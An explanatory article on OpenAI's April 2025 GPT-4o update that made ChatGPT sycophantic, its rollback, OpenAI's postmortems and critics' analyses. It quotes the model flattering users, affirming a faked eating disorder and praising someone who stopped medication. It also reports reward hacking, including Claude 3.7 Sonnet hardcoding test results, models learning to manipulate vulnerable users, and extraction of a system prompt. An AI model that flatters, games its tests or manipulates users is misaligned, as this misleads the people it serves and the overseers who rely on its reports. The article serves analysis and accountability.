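# The 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and how the public received it

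## The April 2025 update and the first week of complaints

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It flattered users and agreed with them so readily that users complained widely on social media over the following weekend. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on Monday 28 April, three days after finishing the release. It published a short account of the failure on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. The episode brought the term "sycophancy" from AI research into general news coverage. Journalists and lawyers later revisited it when investigating cases of users who had become delusional or died after long conversations with GPT-4o.

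Sycophancy in a chatbot is a tendency to please or agree with the user even when doing so is untruthful or against the user's interests. For example, a sycophantic chatbot might call a clumsy short story a "masterpiece" when a user asks whether it is ready to send to a magazine.

### How OpenAI trains and updates ChatGPT

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024, and it was still the default model a year later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two accounts, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and conceded that "a single default" could not suit them all. Because there was only one default personality, any change to it reached a very large number of people almost at once, while the product name stayed the same.

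The name GPT-4o covered a series of models. In its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch and explained how it makes them. Engineers begin with a pre-trained model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict words but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, they first adjust the model to imitate a broad set of good answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, OpenAI's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

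The scores are called reward signals. OpenAI uses several at a time and gives each a weight. Some measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, or whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Others measure whether users like the answer, based partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose people who ask for an opinion on their poem press thumbs-up more often when the answer gushes. The other scores hold the gushing in check if this signal has a small weight, but if the weight is larger, training pushes the model towards gushing, probably not only about poems.

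Before a release, OpenAI runs the candidate model through fixed sets of test questions and safety checks, and staff chat with it to judge how it feels to use, which the company calls a "vibe check". The last step is an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and OpenAI compares their ratings and habits with those of people still on the old one.

The system prompt is a block of written instructions that OpenAI places before every conversation, normally out of the user's sight. OpenAI can rewrite it without retraining the model, so the company changed it first when the complaints came in.

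### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". The release notes gave little more detail. They mentioned better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds".

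Altman acknowledged the problem the same day. When a user on X told him that GPT-4o had been feeling like a yes-man, he replied "yeah it glazes too much" and promised a fix ("glazing" is internet slang for excessive praise). Know Your Meme's *GPT-4o Glazing Users* (2025) and PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's latest build is such a pathological ass-kisser* (2025) both date the reply to 25 April, so it came before most of the screenshots that made the update notorious.

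The complaints arrived over the weekend. A Reddit post on Saturday showing the chatbot's new chummy tone ("Dude. You just said something deep") drew more than 26,000 upvotes in two days. On Sunday a user on X posted an exchange in which he tried to point out the flattery to ChatGPT, and it answered that noticing it put him at "a higher level of self-awareness than most". The post got about 18,000 likes within a day.

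Late on Sunday 27 April Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he thought there were "some very good parts of it", and promised fixes that day and through the week. He referred to more than one update, and OpenAI had also updated GPT-4o on 27 March, when it advertised a model that felt "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". Goedecke wrote in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that people had been making fun of OpenAI's models for sycophancy "for months" and that the April update had made them more sycophantic. OpenAI later withdrew only the latest update.

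The first fix, also late on Sunday, was a new system prompt. A hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing its instructions before and after the change, and Fortune's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) printed both versions. The earlier one included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". The later one told the model to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". As of 30 April, OpenAI had confirmed that it changed the prompt, but not that it removed the line about matching the user's vibe. The prompt was only part of the problem, because OpenAI had also changed the model itself, as Nathan Lambert pointed out in his newsletter Interconnects (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported a similar argument from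 Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behavior is stored in its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and instructions alone will not easily undo it.

On Monday 28 April OpenAI began replacing the model, spreading the change over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. On Tuesday Altman reported that the update was "100% rolled back for free users" and that paying users should follow later that day. In its first post, also published on Tuesday, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described the replacement only as "an earlier version". On 2 May it called the replacement "the previous GPT-4o version". Going by OpenAI's release notes, that should be the March version, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identified it as a version from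 November 2024.

Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, took questions on Reddit within hours of the rollback. On Friday 2 May, OpenAI published a longer post explaining how it had tested the update and why it had released it anyway.

### The examples that spread

A screenshot shows very little about the person who typed the question, and some users may have been trying to get a ridiculous answer. So the users in the exchanges that the press repeated may not have been sincere.

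The most quoted example was a joke business idea. A Reddit user pitched selling literal "shit on a stick" and reported that ChatGPT had called the idea genius and advised putting $30,000 into it. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, calls it his favourite example and quotes the reply, which described the product as "performance art disguised as a gag gift" and credited the user with an "incredible instinct" for balancing absurdity. VentureBeat (2025) also called the idea a gag, and the user had shared the prompt for others to try.

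A user on X jokingly claimed to have diverted a runaway trolley to save a toaster, killing three cows and two cats, in a parody of the philosophical puzzle about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT replied that the user had "prioritized what mattered most" to them in the moment, and that the choice was not wrong but "just revealing". CNN described the scenario as "clearly made-up".

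In the case Bloomberg reported, a user testing ChatGPT pretended to have an eating disorder, described embracing hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate them. ChatGPT's affirmations included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". Someone who was ill might well make the same request, and the reply is more troubling than anything said about the toaster.

No outlet established the motive of the user who claimed to be God. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the user told GPT-4o they felt they were both "god" and a "prophet", and that it congratulated them on "claiming not just connection to God but identity as God". Another user was plainly experimenting in a similar way. *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, a thread on OpenAI's own user forum, lists among that weekend's top Reddit posts one whose author had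 been confirmed as a prophet "in less than 6 messages" and added, "This is dangerous." After the rollback, CNN's Anna Stewart asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, and it answered that "no evidence supports that any human is an actual deity". This was a single question, and more neutral than the claim in the screenshot, so it shows little about how far the model had improved.

The medication story is the hardest to establish, partly because there were at least two of them. In one, a user wrote that they had stopped their "meds" and undergone a spiritual awakening, and the reply began "I am so proud of you". *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* (Gerken, BBC) reported this as one person's account on Reddit, and OpenAI declined to comment on it. In the other, the user had stopped medication and also left their family, whom they held responsible for radio signals. *How an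 embarrassing U-turn exposed a concerning truth about ChatGPT* (Stokel-Walker, Guardian) quoted part of the reply: "Seriously, good for you for standing up for yourself". VentureBeat described what may be the same exchange as one in which the user was only pretending to have paranoid delusions. *New ChatGPT ‘glazes too much,’ says Sam Altman* (Del Valle, The Verge) noted that an editor there entered the same text and got a more measured reply. The retest does not show that the screenshot was false, because chatbot replies vary from one attempt to the next and OpenAI was changing the instructions that weekend.

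Commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News argued over a similar conversation. One dismissed it as bogus because the full transcript showed ChatGPT eventually urging the user to stop and call emergency services. Another replied that ChatGPT gave this warning only after the user asked why it had not mentioned a doctor, which the commenter thought no one in a psychotic break would think to ask. Both may have been right, since the user was probably testing ChatGPT and its early replies were still poor.

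In every medication exchange that the press quoted, the user said they had already stopped treatment, and ChatGPT did not propose it. Griffin (2025) blurred this distinction in the Independent article *ChatGPT cancels latest update after it became ‘dangerously sycophantic’*, writing that the system would encourage users to stop important medical treatment.

Clearly sincere requests produced duller replies. When Goldman asked for feedback on an outline, the reply called her ideas "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". She admitted that this felt good until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. Someone who remarked that a vase recalled a Josef Sudek photograph was called "an absolute bloodhound of beauty". Most users who encountered the April update probably saw this kind of flattery.

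### Mockery, annoyance and alarm

Mocking posts spread the most widely. A meme based on the film *I, Robot* showed a robot labelled "4o" answering a sceptical question with a speech of gratitude for being asked, and it received over 21,000 likes in a day. The writer Tim Urban pasted chapters of his manuscript into ChatGPT and reported that he now felt like Mark Twain. Trade journalists also mocked the update, in PC Gamer's headline and in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

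Others were annoyed that an app they used every day had gotten worse. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025) is typical, and criticizes OpenAI's vague release notes as much as the flattery. Reddit users traded instructions for making the chatbot "go cold". Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, compared the affair to New Coke, the reformulated drink that Coca-Cola had to withdraw in the 1980s. She guessed that testers prefer flattering answers when they compare two side by side, but that people come to hate them once every answer is like that.

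Jang acknowledged on Reddit that some users had enjoyed the outgoing, emoji-heavy personality. *The dangers of sycophancy*, a weekly AI policy briefing from Transformer, called it concerning that "lots of users" seemed to like being flattered.

Most of the week's headlines were about the chatbot's tone, though the BBC and the Independent used the word "dangerously" in theirs. Some reports combined humor with concern. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) joked that few people will ever have to choose between a kitchen appliance and five animals, then warned in the same sentence about people who trust a chatbot's answers too much.

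Most of the people who were alarmed from the start worked in or around AI. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, warned that tuning models to please people makes them dangerous, and that other companies' chatbots had the same problem. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was worried that the company had released a model so plainly at odds with its own Model Spec. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risk from AI, thought people had noticed the sycophancy only because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant", and expected later systems to flatter more skilfully.

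A smaller group worried about how the model was already affecting particular users. Transformer called the release "extremely irresponsible" and singled out the model's responses to people who appeared to be having psychotic episodes, which it thought could easily have become dangerous. Goedecke was troubled that so many people went to ChatGPT for advice or therapy. Mowshowitz's *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reports that Connor Leahy, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, said the number of "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" in his inbox had risen at least tenfold with the update, though he called this purely anecdotal.

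The most specific warning came from an anonymous commenter in the Hacker News thread, who said they knew someone in a rapidly worsening psychotic break who spent long hours talking to ChatGPT. Another commenter knew of three people in what they called a manic relationship with it. Nobody could check either claim. The first commenter had also read that person's chats from after the rollback and thought they were "still pretty bad".

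## OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong

OpenAI explained the failure twice in four days, and the second explanation is much fuller. On 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" while adjusting the model's default personality, and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, OpenAI said, the model gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company treated this partly as a matter of taste, arguing that no single personality can please everyone and that users should get more control over the one they use. In this first explanation, it did not describe how the feedback had entered training, which tests the update had passed, or whether anyone at the company had objected.

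On 2 May OpenAI answered most of those questions and admitted to a worse fault. It wrote that the update had gone beyond flattery into "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and that this raised safety concerns, including about mental health.

OpenAI's defence, at its strongest, is roughly as follows. Its public Model Spec already said that its models should not be sycophantic. The April update did well in the usual checks, and the people who tried it in the A/B test liked it. Some testers had doubts, but according to OpenAI, they thought only that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update, realised within two days that this was a mistake, and rolled it back. It then disclosed that it had overruled its own testers, which few people outside the company would otherwise have known.

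### From training to release

An update to GPT-4o often combines many small changes to training. Engineers test each change separately and then put them together in a single model, and only that model goes through the checks before release.

A model can become flattering at either stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate good answers, it picks up flattery mainly if the examples contain it. In reinforcement learning, it can develop the habit without any such examples if flattering answers score well.

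OpenAI then checks the candidate in four ways. Offline evaluations are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. In vibe checks, experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well talk to the model at length, and OpenAI admits that their verdicts involve "judgment and taste". Safety evaluations mostly test whether a malicious user could get harmful help from the model, and how it answers questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Last, OpenAI runs a small A/B test and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers users prefer when they see both, and how much people use the product.

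A model that failed the main safety evaluations could not be released. OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block launches. Personality problems were not formally a reason to block a launch either. Praising a user's poem involves neither a malicious user nor dangerous information, so a very sycophantic model could easily pass the safety evaluations.

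Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, called this division "kind of naive". She argued that it was odd to treat the model's manner as less pressing than cyberattacks or bioweapons when there was already evidence that chatbots could persuade people of false things. She acknowledged the benefit of hindsight, since the harm from a specific piece of dangerous information is easier to predict than the harm from a change of tone.

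### How helpful changes added up to flattery

OpenAI said the April update included better use of user feedback, better use of memory, and fresher data, among other changes. Each had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the model's sycophancy when combined. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had "been holding sycophancy in check".

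An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a user shows the chatbot a flawed business plan. A frank answer points out the flaw and scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs-up. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs-up has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the frank answer's total is 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering answer's total is 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is one third, and the flattering answer scores higher when *w* is larger.

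| Weight on thumbs-up | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.764 | 0.636 |
| one third | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.36 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| 0.40 | 0.680 | 0.720 |

The example also suggests why separate tests might have missed the problem. Suppose three changes each move 0.12 of the weight from the primary signal to things that users like. The frank answer wins easily when any one change is tested alone, but the flattering answer wins when all three are combined and the weight reaches 0.36. OpenAI has not explained how memory or fresher data would weaken a reward signal, though, so the example fits the new feedback signal better than the other two changes.

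Real training also makes higher-scoring answers more frequent, rather than making the model always give the top-scoring one, and the size of the increase depends on how strongly engineers optimise for the score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this with a standard idealised formula (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on scores derived from people's judgements). Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *β* is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the model gives the flattering answer 10% of the time before training, and thumbs-up has a weight of 0.4, so that flattery scores only 0.04 higher. Flattery then rises to about 14% if *β* is 10, 45% if it is 50, and 86% if it is 100, so a very small difference in score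 can change the model's manner almost completely if optimisation is strong enough.

With many possible answers, the comparison is between the average of e^(*βr*) over answers that agree with the user and the average over answers that correct the user. When *β* is large, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the rest, even if corrections score higher on the whole. If the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs, training has almost nothing to amplify. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a user's false belief, so their result does not directly cover excessive praise for a vase. In their experiments, agreement often scored higher than correction, and the model's behaviour drifted in every set-up.

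The invented example treats each answer's thumbs-up score as known. In practice, no user has rated an answer the model has just written, so something has to predict the rating. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a second model to do this, and that it "likely proved too easy to over-optimize against". If so, ChatGPT may have learned to produce answers that the second model overrated. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but it would help explain why ChatGPT flattered people more than they liked.

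### Do people really reward flattery?

OpenAI's explanation depends on users preferring agreeable answers. The company made this claim cautiously, writing that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and later research supports a claim of about that strength.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, examined three public datasets in which people choose between chatbot answers. It measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from paid crowdworkers, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in a dataset from five countries that samples diverse values. Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the gap came from cases where the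 user was right and agreement was appropriate.

That weakens the simple explanation that people like being flattered. But the gap varied a lot between datasets. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or personal relationships, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable answer, while in the five-country dataset it was 2.3 points in favour of the less agreeable one. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button works more like Chatbot Arena, because the person who asked the question also judges the answer. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder quoted by Lambert, thought sycophancy probably arises in this situation. None of these datasets contains ChatGPT's own ratings, which only OpenAI can examine.

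OpenAI wrote that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did find a broad increase. When they gave 14 models a profile of the user directly before the user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. A long text with nothing personal in it reduced such agreement slightly. However, their users were synthetic and they had written the messages to elicit agreement, so the figure does not show how much memory matters in an ordinary chat. OpenAI also listed memory among the changes in the update, but did not make clear how that change was connected to the effect of what a model reads just before it answers.

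The two posts are also hard to reconcile on whether OpenAI had used thumbs-up data before. On 29 April it described this feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but on 2 May it called the signal "additional" and said the April update "introduced" it. Willison (2025) was surprised that this seemed to be the first time the ratings had influenced the model in this way, since OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, read the post the same way and thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI may previously have used the ratings less directly, for example to choose training examples, but it has not explained the difference.

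### Why the checks did not stop it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, including its tests of the model's behaviour, "generally looked good", but none of them measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but had not made that research part of the release process. Although staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", the company had not specifically asked its hands-on testers to look for it. Some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style.

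So OpenAI relied heavily on the A/B test, which was badly suited to catching the problem. Users who press a feedback button judge one answer at a time. Being told that your question is unusually sharp is pleasant at first, but by the twentieth time it is irritating or no longer believable. A short trial mostly collects first impressions. This is what OpenAI meant by short-term feedback, and Kelsey Piper's comparison with New Coke rested on the same idea.

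There is good evidence that flattery pleases people at first. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants who had talked to a sycophantic model rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. A/B tests measure similar things. The evidence that people then tire of flattery is weaker. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes a three-week study of Americans, in which users became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family. When people could choose between styles of AI, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. Since users in the three-week study increasingly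 turned to the AI for advice, they had probably not tired of its flattery, though the April update may have been cruder than the chatbots in these experiments.

Averaging user ratings may explain more of what went wrong. If most people mildly like a new tone and a few strongly dislike it, the average rating rises while the few complain on social media. The people at risk may be an even smaller group. Some months before the update, Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Manipulating so few users would barely change the overall average.

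OpenAI's evaluation was also somewhat circular, because the company had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then judged it partly by whether it did. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not necessarily that the model had become more useful.

In vibe checks, some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The update's other results were good, and OpenAI launched it because trial users had responded well. On 2 May it called this "the wrong call". Lambert is sympathetic. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, and points out that slightly strange models are common and that it is very hard to say what is wrong with them. Mowshowitz is much less forgiving in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, arguing that if experienced testers think something is off, a company must at least find out why before it launches.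 That seems right. OpenAI has not reported that anyone tried to turn the testers' unease into a question they could test, which might have taken an afternoon.

### What OpenAI promised

In its first post, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also said it would steer the model away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, build more guardrails for honesty, and let users choose among several default personalities. It was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. The promises of 2 May were mostly about process:

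- OpenAI will formally approve the model's behaviour before every launch, and will treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block it, even when the A/B results look good.
- It will add tests for sycophancy to the release process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests more generally.
- It will give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
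- It will sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.
- It will build better tests of whether its models follow the Model Spec.
- It will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" far more than they had a year earlier, and that this use would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

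The first promise on the list matters most because it would have applied to the April decision. Mowshowitz wanted to go further and give the expert testers a veto, though he accepted that the new rule amounts to a form of one. He was stunned that a bad result on behaviour was not already a reason to block a launch.

He also noticed that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs-up data as a reward signal. Emmett Shear thought that using it was the real mistake. He argued that a model that learns to cheat on maths problems produces answers that do not hold up, but a model that learns from users' reactions will try to "hack our minds". OpenAI said it would instead give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is still a measure of whether users are pleased. It did not explain how it would measure this, and a measure of satisfaction may not expose flattery, since most people preferred the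 sycophantic style when Ibrahim and colleagues offered them a choice.

### How people judged the two posts

The first post did not impress many people. Willison called it "relatively thin", though he thought it notable that OpenAI had published anything about a chatbot's personality. Mowshowitz called it "paper thin". One user on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, complained that "there's no accountability" and suspected that OpenAI had trained the model to flatter people so they would use it more and eventually pay. Speaking to Goldman before the second post appeared, the Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo doubted that any quick fix would work, because fully addressing sycophancy would take bigger changes in how companies develop and train models.

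The second post was received much better. Willison was delighted with it and compared it to "a good outage postmortem", the report engineers write after a service goes down, with a timeline, a cause and a list of repairs. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) made the same comparison and praised OpenAI's transparency. Lambert expected people to cite the post as one of the best summaries of how a leading AI company decides to release an updated model. Lowe, who had been criticizing OpenAI on the subject, was glad that it had shared more.

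People who praised OpenAI's candour were often dismayed by what it had disclosed. Steven Adler welcomed the plain statement that OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy, and hoped it would now have tests for every goal in its Model Spec. A few days later, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler (2025) asked what such tests would have shown. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* took OpenAI's post as an admission that the company had not done its homework. In July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) pointed out that sycophancy tests were already publicly available, including a set from Anthropic, a main competitor. The omission is hard to excuse, since these tests existed and OpenAI's own rules already named sycophancy as a fault.

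### What OpenAI left out

In both posts, OpenAI left out how many people took part in the A/B test, how long it lasted, and how large the improvement was, so outsiders cannot judge whether the good result was strong evidence that OpenAI misread or weak evidence that it should have distrusted. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals before and after the update, so outsiders cannot check how much the primary signal had weakened. It also did not report how many testers had objected or who approved the release.

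OpenAI was also less certain of its diagnosis than most retellings suggest, using the phrases "early assessment", "may have played a part" and "we believe". The obvious way to confirm a cause would be to retrain the model without one of the changes, such as the thumbs signal, and see whether the flattery goes away, but OpenAI did not report doing this in either post. John Pressman, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the second post was better than nothing but too vague to show whether this was "a deployment booboo or a five alarm fire". Mowshowitz thought the post gave enough detail about the release decision to show that the process was close to a five-alarm fire, but agreed that much less was known about the training.

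Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had written on X that the update launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects", according to Georgetown Law. OpenAI's two posts left out this possible cause and discussed system prompts only as part of the repair. The system message and the training may both have contributed to the flattery, but OpenAI never said how much came from each. Georgetown Law also asked how OpenAI had told users that the answers they received that weekend might have fuelled their anger or encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had announced the rollback publicly, but neither post mentions notifying users individually.

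OpenAI said the model it restored had "more balanced responses" but did not say which version it was. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* dates it to November 2024. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, identifies it as the March version. If the report is right, the "balanced" model was one of the two that Altman had complained about on the Sunday night.

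## The critics' explanation of what went wrong

OpenAI said it had weighed feedback wrongly in the April update and then made a bad decision to launch it. Few critics disputed this, but they disagreed about why it happened. Several AI safety writers blamed a known weakness in training models on human approval, and worried that a company that released a model with such an obvious fault would miss subtler ones. Former staff, lawyers and consumer advocates thought the cause was commercial, because OpenAI measured its success partly by whether people came back.

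Both explanations could be right, but neither depends on the other. A charity with no interest in growth could make the mistake the safety writers describe, and a company that knew how to train a frank chatbot could still choose a flattering one to increase usage.

### The argument from training

The safety writers' argument is roughly that if engineers score a model on whether people like its answers, it learns whatever makes people like them, which may include things those people would object to if they noticed. A written rule does not prevent this, they say, since OpenAI's Model Spec already told the model not to be sycophantic. They think OpenAI caught the April update only because the flattery was so crude. They conclude that a less visible fault would have stayed in ChatGPT, and that such faults will do more damage as models become more capable.

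There is good evidence for the first step, including experiments by Shapira and colleagues in which optimisation increased agreement with false beliefs. Emmett Shear, who feared that models would learn to manipulate the users who score them, traced the problem to the balance between imitation and reward. He argued that a model that relies too much on imitation copies the surface of good answers without learning their purpose, which makes it somewhat ineffective, while a model that relies too much on reward learns shortcuts to a high score. Ryan Lowe was more modest, writing of thumbs-up data, "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong."

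Shear wanted companies to stop taking reward signals from users. That might help less than he hoped, because many other reward signals also come from people. Even paid crowdworkers leaned towards agreeable answers in the data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined.

Steven Adler told Goldman that OpenAI might try to train the flattery out and instead teach the model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". The retrained model might stop calling a user's flawed business plan genius but still not mention the flaw, and users would be unlikely to post screenshots of the omission. Adler was predicting what a repair might do; the April update itself flattered users openly. OpenAI believed that its primary reward signal had kept sycophancy under control before April, so training against sycophancy probably works to some extent. Zvi Mowshowitz drew a more worrying lesson from this, arguing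 that a new signal can undo an old fix and that a company therefore has to keep testing for problems it thinks it has solved.

The third step is the weakest, because some of OpenAI's own testers did notice that something was wrong. Willison (2025) thought the "biggest miss" was that the company trusted automated tests and A/B results over these testers. This is more encouraging than the safety writers' explanation, since people talking to the model found a fault that no test measured. But testers can catch only the faults that show up in conversation. They would probably miss slightly wrong drug doses given in a pleasant and sensible tone.

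The last step depends on how careful OpenAI had been. John Pressman, who had found the second post too vague to judge, thought it would be bad news if the company had taken every reasonable precaution. That would mean care is not enough to prevent a release like this. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had made very basic mistakes, which he counted as good news because it could fix them. He added that faults like this make the product worse, so AI companies have a commercial reason to repair them. Mowshowitz seems right, but that makes the episode weaker evidence for the safety writers' larger claim. OpenAI skipped an obvious test, so its failure reveals little about what would get past a company that ran one.

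But Mowshowitz had another example that did not involve flattery or pleasing a human judge. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released earlier in 2025, tended to cheat on programming tasks by writing in the expected test results instead of solving the problem. In both cases, the model learned to exploit a gap between what the score measured and what the developer wanted.

Mowshowitz expects such gaps to become harder to avoid as training covers more tasks and models get better at finding loopholes. If, hypothetically, each training task had a 1% chance of containing an exploitable loophole, ten tasks would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and 300 tasks would have about a 95% chance. One loophole need not spoil a model, since the effect also depends on how often training rewards exploiting it, but no company can expect to eliminate every loophole by checking.

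### The commercial charge

Critics, including the suspicious user on OpenAI's forum, were already making the commercial argument in the week of the rollback. Goedecke called sycophancy a "dark pattern", a term for product design that manipulates users for the company's benefit. Four former technologists from US consumer-protection and justice agencies made the point more mildly in the Georgetown Law brief, writing that AI companies have an incentive to make products people enjoy and that an agreeable chatbot is one way to do it.

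Lawyers have gone much further. Tech Justice Law's *A.Brooks AMENDED OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic", knowing that it would make some users depressed or psychotic. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), eight US states claimed in October 2026 that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust. Some of these allegations concern decisions other than the April update. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for instance, accuses Altman of rushing the original GPT-4o to market a year before that update.

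Critics argued that OpenAI put growth ahead of its users' interests when it released the April 2025 update. They reasoned that OpenAI treated return visits as a measure of success, that flattery makes people come back, and that OpenAI launched the update, which did well on that measure, over the objections of the staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone. They were mostly guessing about these premises until the New York Times published an investigation in November 2025.

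### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed employees including executives, safety engineers and researchers. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Readers cannot check the anonymous accounts, but the reporters say how many people confirmed the most important details.

Nick Turley joined OpenAI in 2022 after working at Dropbox and Instacart, and became head of ChatGPT. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley said on the record that this was controversial because OpenAI had until then judged its work by whether it impressed people as research. He recalled colleagues asking why it would matter whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had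 become an important measure, and Turley was overseeing the update to GPT-4o.

Engineers made many candidate versions of the model, each with a slightly different training recipe, to improve its science, coding and less tangible qualities such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and tried those on some users in an A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

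HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for the vibe check. A member of that team told the reporters that HH had felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The reporters wrote that "performance metrics won out over vibes", and OpenAI released HH on 25 April.

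On the Monday after the launch, the ChatGPT teams met in an improvised war room to find out what had happened. They concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, which matches the explanation OpenAI published that week.

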